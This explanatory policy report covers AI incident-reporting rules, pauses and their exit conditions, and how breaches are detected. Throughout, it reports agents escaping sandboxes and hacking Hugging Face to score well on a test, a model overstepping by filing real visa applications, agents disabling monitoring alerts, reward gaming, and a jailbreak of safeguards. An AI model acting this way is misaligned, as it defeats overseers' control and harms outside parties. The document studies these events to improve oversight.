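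SB 53 requires little beyond the report itself. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports and, from 2027, send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of them each year. It may also pass individual reports to them or to the federal government, but nobody has to investigate.

A response fixed in advance is quick and hard to dispute, but it may suit an unforeseen event badly. It seems sensible to fix a first step that causes little disruption, such as stopping a test run and preserving the logs, and to leave major decisions to people who have seen the evidence.

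### Capability and growth triggers

The capability triggers in company frameworks follow a pattern that Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits to having particular protections in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delaying deployment or development if those protections aren't ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The practice is slightly older than the essay, since Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

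If-then commitments appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive, because they can still agree on what to do when one does. A sceptic who signs one expects it to require almost no action. The weak point is the "if" condition, because someone has to run a test that can detect the dangerous capability, and run it before the capability does any damage.

Anthropic's 2025 policy handled timing differently, with a trigger based on growth. A model had to go through full testing, even if nobody suspected a danger, once its effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had risen fourfold or six months of further fine-tuning had accumulated. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold rise takes about seven months, so the two conditions would have taken a similar time to meet.

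The rule was easy to apply, but neither number measured danger. A model might gain a worrying skill after a twofold rise, or gain none after a tenfold rise. This hardly matters when the response is only more testing, but it would be a serious problem if the response were a shutdown.

These figures no longer apply because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), the new version replaced the earlier commitments to pause or halt with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out plans, and Risk Reports, which assess dangers.

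### Reporting deadlines

Legislators have mostly preferred triggers based on incidents. The deadlines for a first report vary a good deal.

| Rule | Kind of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California and Illinois | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
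| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The 24-hour notice goes to a police force or other safety authority that could act on the danger, while the ordinary report goes to the state office that collects such reports. In early December 2026, only California's duty is in force among the three states.

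The clocks also start at different points. California's law as enacted clearly counts the 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident, although a California Assembly committee's summary of the bill describes them as running from the incident itself, which would be much stricter. In Illinois, the clock starts once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so the developer can't wait until its investigation is complete. Under the EU code, the clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

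A report written in 72 hours will often be wrong in places, but waiting for a complete one can be worse. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. A short deadline for a rough first report, followed by corrections, would suit such cases better than a long deadline for a polished one. California's law already lets developers file amended reports.

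### What counts as an incident

A deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if this results in death or bodily injury;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
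- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The law separately defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

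Fischer and Presta write that the New York and Illinois laws use essentially the same definition as California's. The two laws' shorter deadlines will therefore bring in reports sooner, but not many more of them.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition still requires harm, but it is much wider than the Californian one, since one seriously ill person or one badly damaged building might be enough.

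American federal guidance takes a different approach. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits or oversight its operator set up. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

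Another episode that Hoefer describes shows the difference. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them. This looks like a control incident under the federal guidance, but it almost certainly doesn't count as an incident under the state laws, because the unprocessed applications injured nobody.

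The guidance excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause of the agent's conduct. Counting these cases separately makes sense because developers need different defences against a model that an attacker has tricked than against one that crosses a boundary unprompted.

### The Hugging Face incident and the words that decided it

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what should have been an isolated environment. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for information that would help them do well in the test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The newspaper also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents took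 over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

If the incident had been reportable and the clocks had started on 19 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, the EU code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches on 24 July, and California's 15-day deadline on 3 August. But California's clock never started because, according to state officials, the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

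The clause on loss of control applies only to a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". Nobody had been hurt when OpenAI lost control of its models, so the clause did not require OpenAI to report the incident, as it would have without that condition.

The clause on catastrophic risk is not triggered either, for a similar reason. The agents' conduct fits the clause closely, because they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and evaded their developer's control. But the damage does not fit, as nothing suggests that the break-in cost a billion dollars, let alone that it injured 50 people. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) likewise says the law's bar is high because it requires deaths, injuries or the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk.

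The deception clause is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require an injury. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that try to elicit deception would probably not apply. But the agents would have had to deceive OpenAI, and escaping from a closed environment isn't necessarily deceiving the people who built it. Their behavior would also have had to demonstrate a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. A developer could have made a respectable case for or against this, depending on whether it wanted to report.

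This result fits poorly with the law's purpose. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that timely reports would keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". An escape that injures nobody is a very good example of an emerging risk, but the definition mostly excludes such risks until they have caused an injury.

EU law is less clear. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting them, but the guidance is not binding.

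### Proposals to lower the line

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to cover frontier models during training and testing. It also wanted the law to make developers monitor these models for potential serious incidents. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, quotes OpenAI's definition of such incidents, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's secrets.

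The word "could" is an improvement because a report would no longer have to wait for an injury. The Hugging Face break-in would count, but the definition is rather narrowly tailored to that incident. It would probably exclude the visa applications, because the model used a public website and took no secrets. It would probably also exclude the false tip to the police. A definition based on what the agent did to its operator's controls, like the one in the federal guidance, covers more of what has gone wrong.

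State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, instead called it a mistake to have replaced his vetoed bill, SB 1047, with a narrower law, according to Pho. On 4 September he joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework that outsiders would verify. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they did not mean the framework to replace legislation. They turned to the companies because they expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

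GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, made the broadest proposals. Its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of serious cases and make developers preserve specified data. Without logs, even a report filed promptly may contain very little.

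On the same day, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including a duty to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies responded in November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces proposals to expand incident reporting and to let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The agencies also proposed cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

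None of this is law yet. The two AI safety bills that Newsom signed in September set standards for outside auditors and create a register of them, but do not require developers to hire an auditor. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026) reported on 26 November that the governor was "ready to go" with a special session but wanted the legislature's leaders to agree first. His term ends in January. As of the start of December, it is unclear whether a repeat of the Hugging Face incident would have to be reported in California.

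SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

Another provision, which might be more useful, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer may then choose to follow that document instead, but breaks state law if it fails to comply with it. California could perhaps use this provision to give voluntary federal guidance some legal force, though only against developers that opt in.

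### False alarms and misses

Lowering a trigger's threshold catches more of the events that matter but also produces more false alarms. The right threshold depends on how burdensome the response is.

Let *p* be the chance that a given event is a sign of serious danger, *a* the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *m* the cost of ignoring a real one. Ignoring the event has an expected cost of *pm*, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a* in wasted effort. It is worth responding when *pm* is larger, which means when

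*p* > *a* / (*a* + *m*).

Suppose a report costs the company and the agency a combined $20,000 in staff time, and missing a real warning leads on average to $20 million of damage. Then a report is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger is above about 0.1%. If the response is instead a shutdown that costs $20 million, the chance has to be above 50%.

The threshold for a response should therefore rise with the burden the response imposes. SB 53 sets a very high threshold for a response that is not at all burdensome. A threshold of 50 casualties might be defensible for taking a model off the market, but it is strange for filling in a form that asks for the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether the model was in internal use.

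The best argument for a high reporting threshold is that it limits the number of reports. Suppose developers' monitors record 10,000 unexpected actions by agents in a year, of which 20 are signs of serious danger. A narrow definition of a reportable event captures 2 of the 20 and no harmless events, while a broad one captures 18 along with 600 harmless events. Only about 3% of those 618 reports matter, and if each takes two days to read and check, the agency needs about six full-time staff. That is a modest number for 16 more warnings, but only if the agency has those staff and they still read carefully after hundreds of reports.

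Reports also create legal risk for the company that writes them. As Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and when the engineers knew is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as safety researchers. This risk is no longer theoretical, since California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over its agents' cyberattacks. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but officials may still share them with other parts of government. GovAI suggests piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some protection to developers who report early and honestly. The protection would have to be narrow, so that a company couldn't gain immunity for a reckless test just by reporting it honestly.

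Accepting some false alarms also produces evidence that is useful in the longer term. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. The law was supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, but it can't produce much if almost nothing reaches its threshold. Near misses can provide evidence without anyone being harmed. In November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. Nobody was harmed, and the company could still learn something about its training. Other developers could learn from the incident only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

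### An early-warning system modelled on bank supervision

The reporting rules above deal with one event at one company. In a July 2026 paper, Mehta argues that this leaves two gaps: a finding may not reach anyone who can act on it, and nobody watches for dangers that build up across several companies. Mehta proposes a remedy that borrows from Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the 2008 financial crisis. It covers AI systems that developers use internally. The most capable models are usually used internally first, and this use is the least regulated.

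In the first layer, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse. It would sort them by severity and pass them to a working group for the relevant danger, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft of a model. Each group would already have planned its first steps, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access. The clearinghouse could also see patterns that no single company can. For example, if the same trick for defeating safeguards worked at two laboratories within one reporting period, that would itself trigger a response.

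The second layer works like a bank's capital requirements. Banks with riskier assets must hold more capital, and developers with riskier models would have to accept tighter controls, including more audits, less access to tools and slower deployment. Mehta proposes three measures of risk. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*,

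where *C* is the model's effective training compute, *A* its autonomy and *R* its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most extreme system in the industry so far. If a company takes a model with a reach of 0.1 and connects it to enough internal systems to raise that to 0.5, its score rises fivefold although the model itself hasn't changed. This captures something that a test of the model alone would miss.

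Cumulative Red-Team Hours measures how thoroughly people have tried to make the model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access, then adds up the results. In Mehta's illustrative figures, full access to a model's internals has a weight of 1 and ordinary outside access a weight of 0.2. A thousand hours by fully independent testers with ordinary access would count as 200. The remaining measure, the Alignment Robustness Score, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure.

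Mehta prefers trailing triggers to cliff triggers. A cliff trigger imposes the whole response at a fixed line, which gives laboratories a reason to hide progress towards the line or to rush across it before the rule takes effect. A trailing trigger tightens controls gradually, based on measurements from the past few weeks or quarters. Because a gradual rule could be too slow for a sudden jump, Mehta keeps one type of cliff trigger, under which a model that crosses a declared threshold in a dangerous-capability test would face tighter controls at once.

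Not every response would be automatic. When an index of how fast capabilities were rising across the industry triggered a response, the coordinator would have to make a public decision about the controls and give its reasons, but it would be free to choose what to do.

Laboratories would have a strong incentive to manipulate these numbers. Banks did this with their own risk models, and the Basel rules now prevent a bank's own calculation from falling below 72.5% of the standard one. Mehta proposes a similar floor, along with standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and audits of the scores.

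The routing layer looks useful even if the measures are poor, since it mainly requires agreed forms, contacts and plans. The buffers are much more speculative. The paper reports no experiments, and its weights are placeholders. Estimates of a model's autonomy have no check comparable to the requirement that a bank's balance sheet add up. There is also no institution that could rescue a misaligned AI the way a central bank can rescue a failing financial system with money. Mehta acknowledges these limits and the danger that the ratios would give false assurance. The system would begin as a voluntary pilot, because neither of the American agencies the paper names has the power to demand reports.

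### Harm that comes before the trigger

The most serious objection to triggers is that the harm may be done before anything triggers a response. The break-in at Hugging Face had been over for six days when OpenAI noticed something wrong, so even a one-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference to the victim.

A similar argument has started over California's plans. The November recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to automate AI research once that use created a material risk of catastrophe, but they advise against an immediate cap. A campaign called AI Special Session wants the cap now, arguing in its *Newsom* appeal that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

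One reply is to watch for earlier signs, such as near misses, which come before accidents, and weak versions of a capability, which usually come before strong ones. Google DeepMind's early-warning tests have alert thresholds for this purpose. The Future of Life Institute's comparison records that this worked with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and bringing safeguards forward. California's proposed shutdown power would also be used before harm occurs. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes it as requiring compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing control.

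Another reply is to leave a safety margin large enough to cover the growth that can happen between one test and the time safeguards are ready. Suppose effective compute doubles every four months, and a developer tests every six months and needs three more months to install safeguards. In those nine months, compute grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, so the alert would have to go off at roughly a fifth of the compute at which the danger begins. Faster growth requires a much larger margin. If compute doubled every two months, the alert would have to go off at less than a twentieth.

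This calculation assumes that capability rises smoothly with compute and that someone knows roughly where the danger begins, but neither is certain. Developers can partly compensate by testing more often and preparing safeguards in advance, since both shorten the nine months.

A margin is also useless to a developer that can't stop. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, makes this point in lectures introduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). Speaking for himself, he argues that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later when it matters. Someone who accepts this can still want triggers, but would not rely on them until developers have built and tested those measures.

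## Pauses and the conditions for ending them

A pause is a temporary halt to an activity, such as training a model or letting customers use it. It is the strongest response that AI triggers commonly start. The exit condition is what someone must show before the activity can resume. If a company promises only to stop "until it is safe", it can resume whenever it feels confident.

The losses from a pause grow every day, while the alarm that started it tends to fade. The people who decide whether the condition for ending the pause has been met are therefore under the most pressure to say yes when outsiders have stopped paying attention.

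### Four kinds of exit condition

The simplest exit condition is a date. Anyone can check whether it has passed, and the company knows in advance roughly what the pause will cost, so it may agree more readily. But a date gives the company no reason to repair anything. The company can wait, or spend the time preparing a bigger training run to start when the pause ends. Choosing the right date is also hard. If a repair could take anywhere from one to six weeks, with every length equally likely, a two-week pause will end before the repair is finished four times out of five.

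If a pause lasts until the company completes a fix, the company has an incentive to work quickly, but also to define the problem narrowly. Suppose a model escapes through a misconfigured network. An engineer might correct the configuration in an afternoon and meet the condition without anyone asking why the model tried to get out.

Requiring a model to pass a test before a pause ends can reveal faults that nobody put on the repair list. It also gives the company a reason to pick an easy test or train the model on something very similar. The test may also measure the wrong thing. After its models broke into real systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not indicated such severe misalignment. Those models would have met an exit condition based on these audits. Anthropic has since added a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no legitimate solution.

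When an outside body must approve the end of a pause, the company losing money from the pause no longer makes the decision. The company has to persuade that body, which usually means handing over evidence. It may also lobby, or offer concessions that have little to do with the danger. The outside body may be slow or poorly informed.

### The pauses of 2026

Most of the pauses of 2026 combined a fix with some testing, and in all but one the developer decided when to resume.

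| What stopped | Trigger | What went on | Who decided | Stated exit condition | When and on what evidence work resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of its strictest security rules, from 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that met the rules | OpenAI | Each job meets the new security standard | Job by job, on OpenAI's own checks |
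| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Hugging Face incident | Some other research; customer products | OpenAI | Safer research environments and wider monitoring | After two weeks, on OpenAI's own judgment |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face incident and signs about Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | OpenAI | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | 28 August, with new requirements in place |
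| OpenAI: training and tool-using work with its most capable models, from about 20 September | A research model reached the internet | Work without tools | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | 1 October, after attempted break-outs and repairs |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Break-ins during earlier evaluations | Other evaluations | Anthropic | New containment and monitoring | By 31 August, with new controls and rules for outside testers |
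| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | The same break-ins | Lower-risk training | Anthropic | A new monitor; manual review for some environments | Mostly by 31 August; some were still waiting |
| Anthropic: all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from 12 June | A reported way round Fable 5's safeguards | Its other models | US Commerce Department | The government's security concerns addressed | 1 July for Fable 5, after a new safeguard and government tests |

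OpenAI's August restrictions covered only part of its work. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time. For Astra, it moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and customer-facing work continued. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

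Sorting the work like this is sensible, since a blanket halt would also have stopped the research that was meant to end it. The exit conditions were weak, though. OpenAI publicly described its two-week halt on 18 August, after it had ended. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment before restarting the largest run, but didn't say how much. It restarted that run ten days later, citing its new requirements.

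About three weeks after that, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped work again. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the halt to a different disclosure, made hours before OpenAI announced the halt. Over the summer, agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions, and in one case had reposted public financial information elsewhere. OpenAI later attributed the halt to the configuration error. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again.

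This halt ended on 1 October, after 11 days. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It concluded that it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

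This is much better evidence than the passage of two weeks, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the failures. But the conclusion doesn't rule out a difficult route that agents could hide, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. OpenAI had also attacked its own research environments during the August halt. Some of the flaws found in September may have been new, but the August round probably missed others.

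Outsiders could not check any of this before work resumed. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks late, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published flaws they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

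Anthropic's August pauses followed the break-ins it had reported in July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now cut off internet access by default and, before the real test, let the model try to break out under supervision. They must also check that each exercise can be solved, because a model given an impossible task often looks for a way round it.

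ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the outside evaluations restarted before Anthropic had finished investigating. That is defensible if the aim was only containment, since engineers can seal a test environment without knowing why a model left it. But Anthropic blamed the break-ins partly on the models, which had explained away signs that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic was still studying both problems when testing resumed.

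An earlier pause at Anthropic had a more demanding exit condition. In April the company froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring systems it trains models on, for about a month. Staff flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Each flagged environment had to be repaired and given a new certificate before it could be used in another training run. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set "strict exit criteria" for teams to meet before returning to their old jobs.

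Even so, this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, which is where the break-ins reported in July happened. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. A rule that faulty environments must be fixed before they return to use does little good if a reviewer can wrongly decide that there is nothing to fix. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

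### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The one pause that a government imposed began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

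A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it, and officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, helped draft it, according to *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026).

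The letter cited national security but gave no specifics. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a prompt that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the prompt gave attackers little they didn't already have, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion.

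*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but describes the required steps as unclear. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, thought both extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

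On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, although this was the version with fewer safeguards. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The lifting of the restrictions had little visible connection to the order's wording. The order concerned foreign nationals, yet Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns about foreign access. Export control was probably just the quickest legal power available. Paubox reports that Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as work to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Another developer could not learn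 from either phrase what it had to do to get a model back. Christopher Padilla, a former head of export administration at the department, welcomed the outcome but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have also started drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily others could discover the technique. A law could use such a scale to set one score that justifies withdrawing a model and a lower score that the developer must reach to restore it.

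### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX was a pause with a much fuller exit condition. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor activated an automatic system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed two days later. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

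The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX ended when the FAA approved a specific list of changes. Airlines had to install new software that made MCAS compare two sensors and stopped it from repeatedly pushing the nose down. They also had to separate some wiring, revise the crew's procedures, test the sensors and fly each aircraft before it carried passengers again. Pilots needed new training, including time in a simulator. European regulators did their own review and approved the aircraft two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

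For much of 2019, Boeing predicted that the grounded 737 MAX would return to service that year. In June, FAA pilots using a simulator found another fault, in how a flight-control computer processed data, which Boeing also had to correct. In December, the head of the FAA told Boeing that its timetable was unrealistic. The grounding would probably have been much shorter if it could have ended once Boeing was confident the plane was ready.

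The AI pauses, like Boeing's, followed real failures and stopped only part of the business (Boeing went on building the MAX until January 2020). At both OpenAI and Boeing, testing during the pause found faults that nobody had been looking for.

OpenAI and Anthropic restarted without an outside body confirming their repairs. They described the changes in some detail, but mostly after work had resumed, and an inspector cannot check "stronger isolation" as simply as a software version. An outside body did approve Fable 5's return from suspension, but it published no list of required changes. None of the AI pauses had a second review comparable to the one European regulators gave the Boeing 737 MAX.

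The difference in how long the pauses lasted is less informative, because nobody died in the AI incidents and a developer can patch its own servers without sending mechanics to hundreds of aircraft. Aviation also had long-established standards, and investigators could trace the crashes to a sensor and a piece of software. Anthropic calls the prevention of misaligned behaviour "unsettled science", so a regulator would struggle to write an equally definite list of conditions for ending a pause. Outside approval also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The FAA had certified the MAX before the crashes, after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

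### Who should end a pause

Developers have a good argument for discretion when speed matters. Under OpenAI's new monitoring rules, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule sensibly makes pausing the default, and no government agency could act that quickly.

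Developers also know their systems better than anyone else. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to a nonexistent "reviewer" and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version. An outside inspector would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI promises more broadly to slow or stop whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable risk.

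A company that decides when a pause ends may also be more willing to start one. By the same arithmetic as for false alarms, a less expensive pause is justified at a lower chance of real danger. Suppose a pause costs $10 million a day and ignoring the danger would cost the company $1 billion. If the company can resume after 11 days, it should pause once the chance of danger passes about 10%. If an agency takes 60 days to approve the restart, that threshold rises to almost 38%.

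That calculation leaves out everybody else's losses. If the danger would cost the company and the public $10 billion together, even the 60-day pause is worthwhile at any probability above about 6%. Between 6% and 38%, the company would carry on even though the public would be better off if it stopped. The same conflict arises every day of a pause, when the company decides whether to continue it.

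Events in August and September also count against leaving the decision entirely to developers. OpenAI judged its new requirements good enough to restart its largest run, and within a month a model had reached the internet through a configuration error. The restart and the error may have involved different systems, but the company had presented its new controls as protection for its research environments generally. An outside reviewer might have missed the error too, but it would not have had its own training run waiting on the decision.

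One compromise is to let developers start any pause and end minor ones themselves, but require outside approval to resume work after an incident serious enough to report. A short deadline for the reviewer would limit the added delay and so make companies less reluctant to pause. Legislators would then have to decide whether work can resume if the reviewer misses the deadline. A 1938 US law let drugs go on sale if the regulator missed its deadline, but since 1962 they have had to wait for approval.

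## Detection: how a breach comes to be known

A regulator can't penalise a developer for skipping a test, or make it pause, unless someone can show that it did so, and most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers. A company whose model passed a test for biological-weapons risks looks much the same from outside as one that never ran the test, provided both publish a reassuring statement at launch.

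Evidence of a breach can come from the developer's own reports, from document requests, government tests and audits, or from employees, victims and outside watchdogs, but these channels overlap less than is desirable.

### What developers report about themselves

Developers know the most about their models, because only their staff work with unreleased ones every day. Large developers publish summaries with each new model. SB 53 also requires them to send the state catastrophic-risk assessments that cover the models they use internally, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*. Brookings, a Washington think tank, values the quarterly summaries and incident reports because they let the state follow a company over time instead of checking it only at launch.

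The weakness of incident reports is that the developer decides what goes into them. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, staff first decide whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, then determine whether any law requires a report. If they get either step wrong, even by honest mistake, the state may never learn of the event.

Models can also interfere with the records, and a company can't report what its monitors didn't record. California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October 2026 disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

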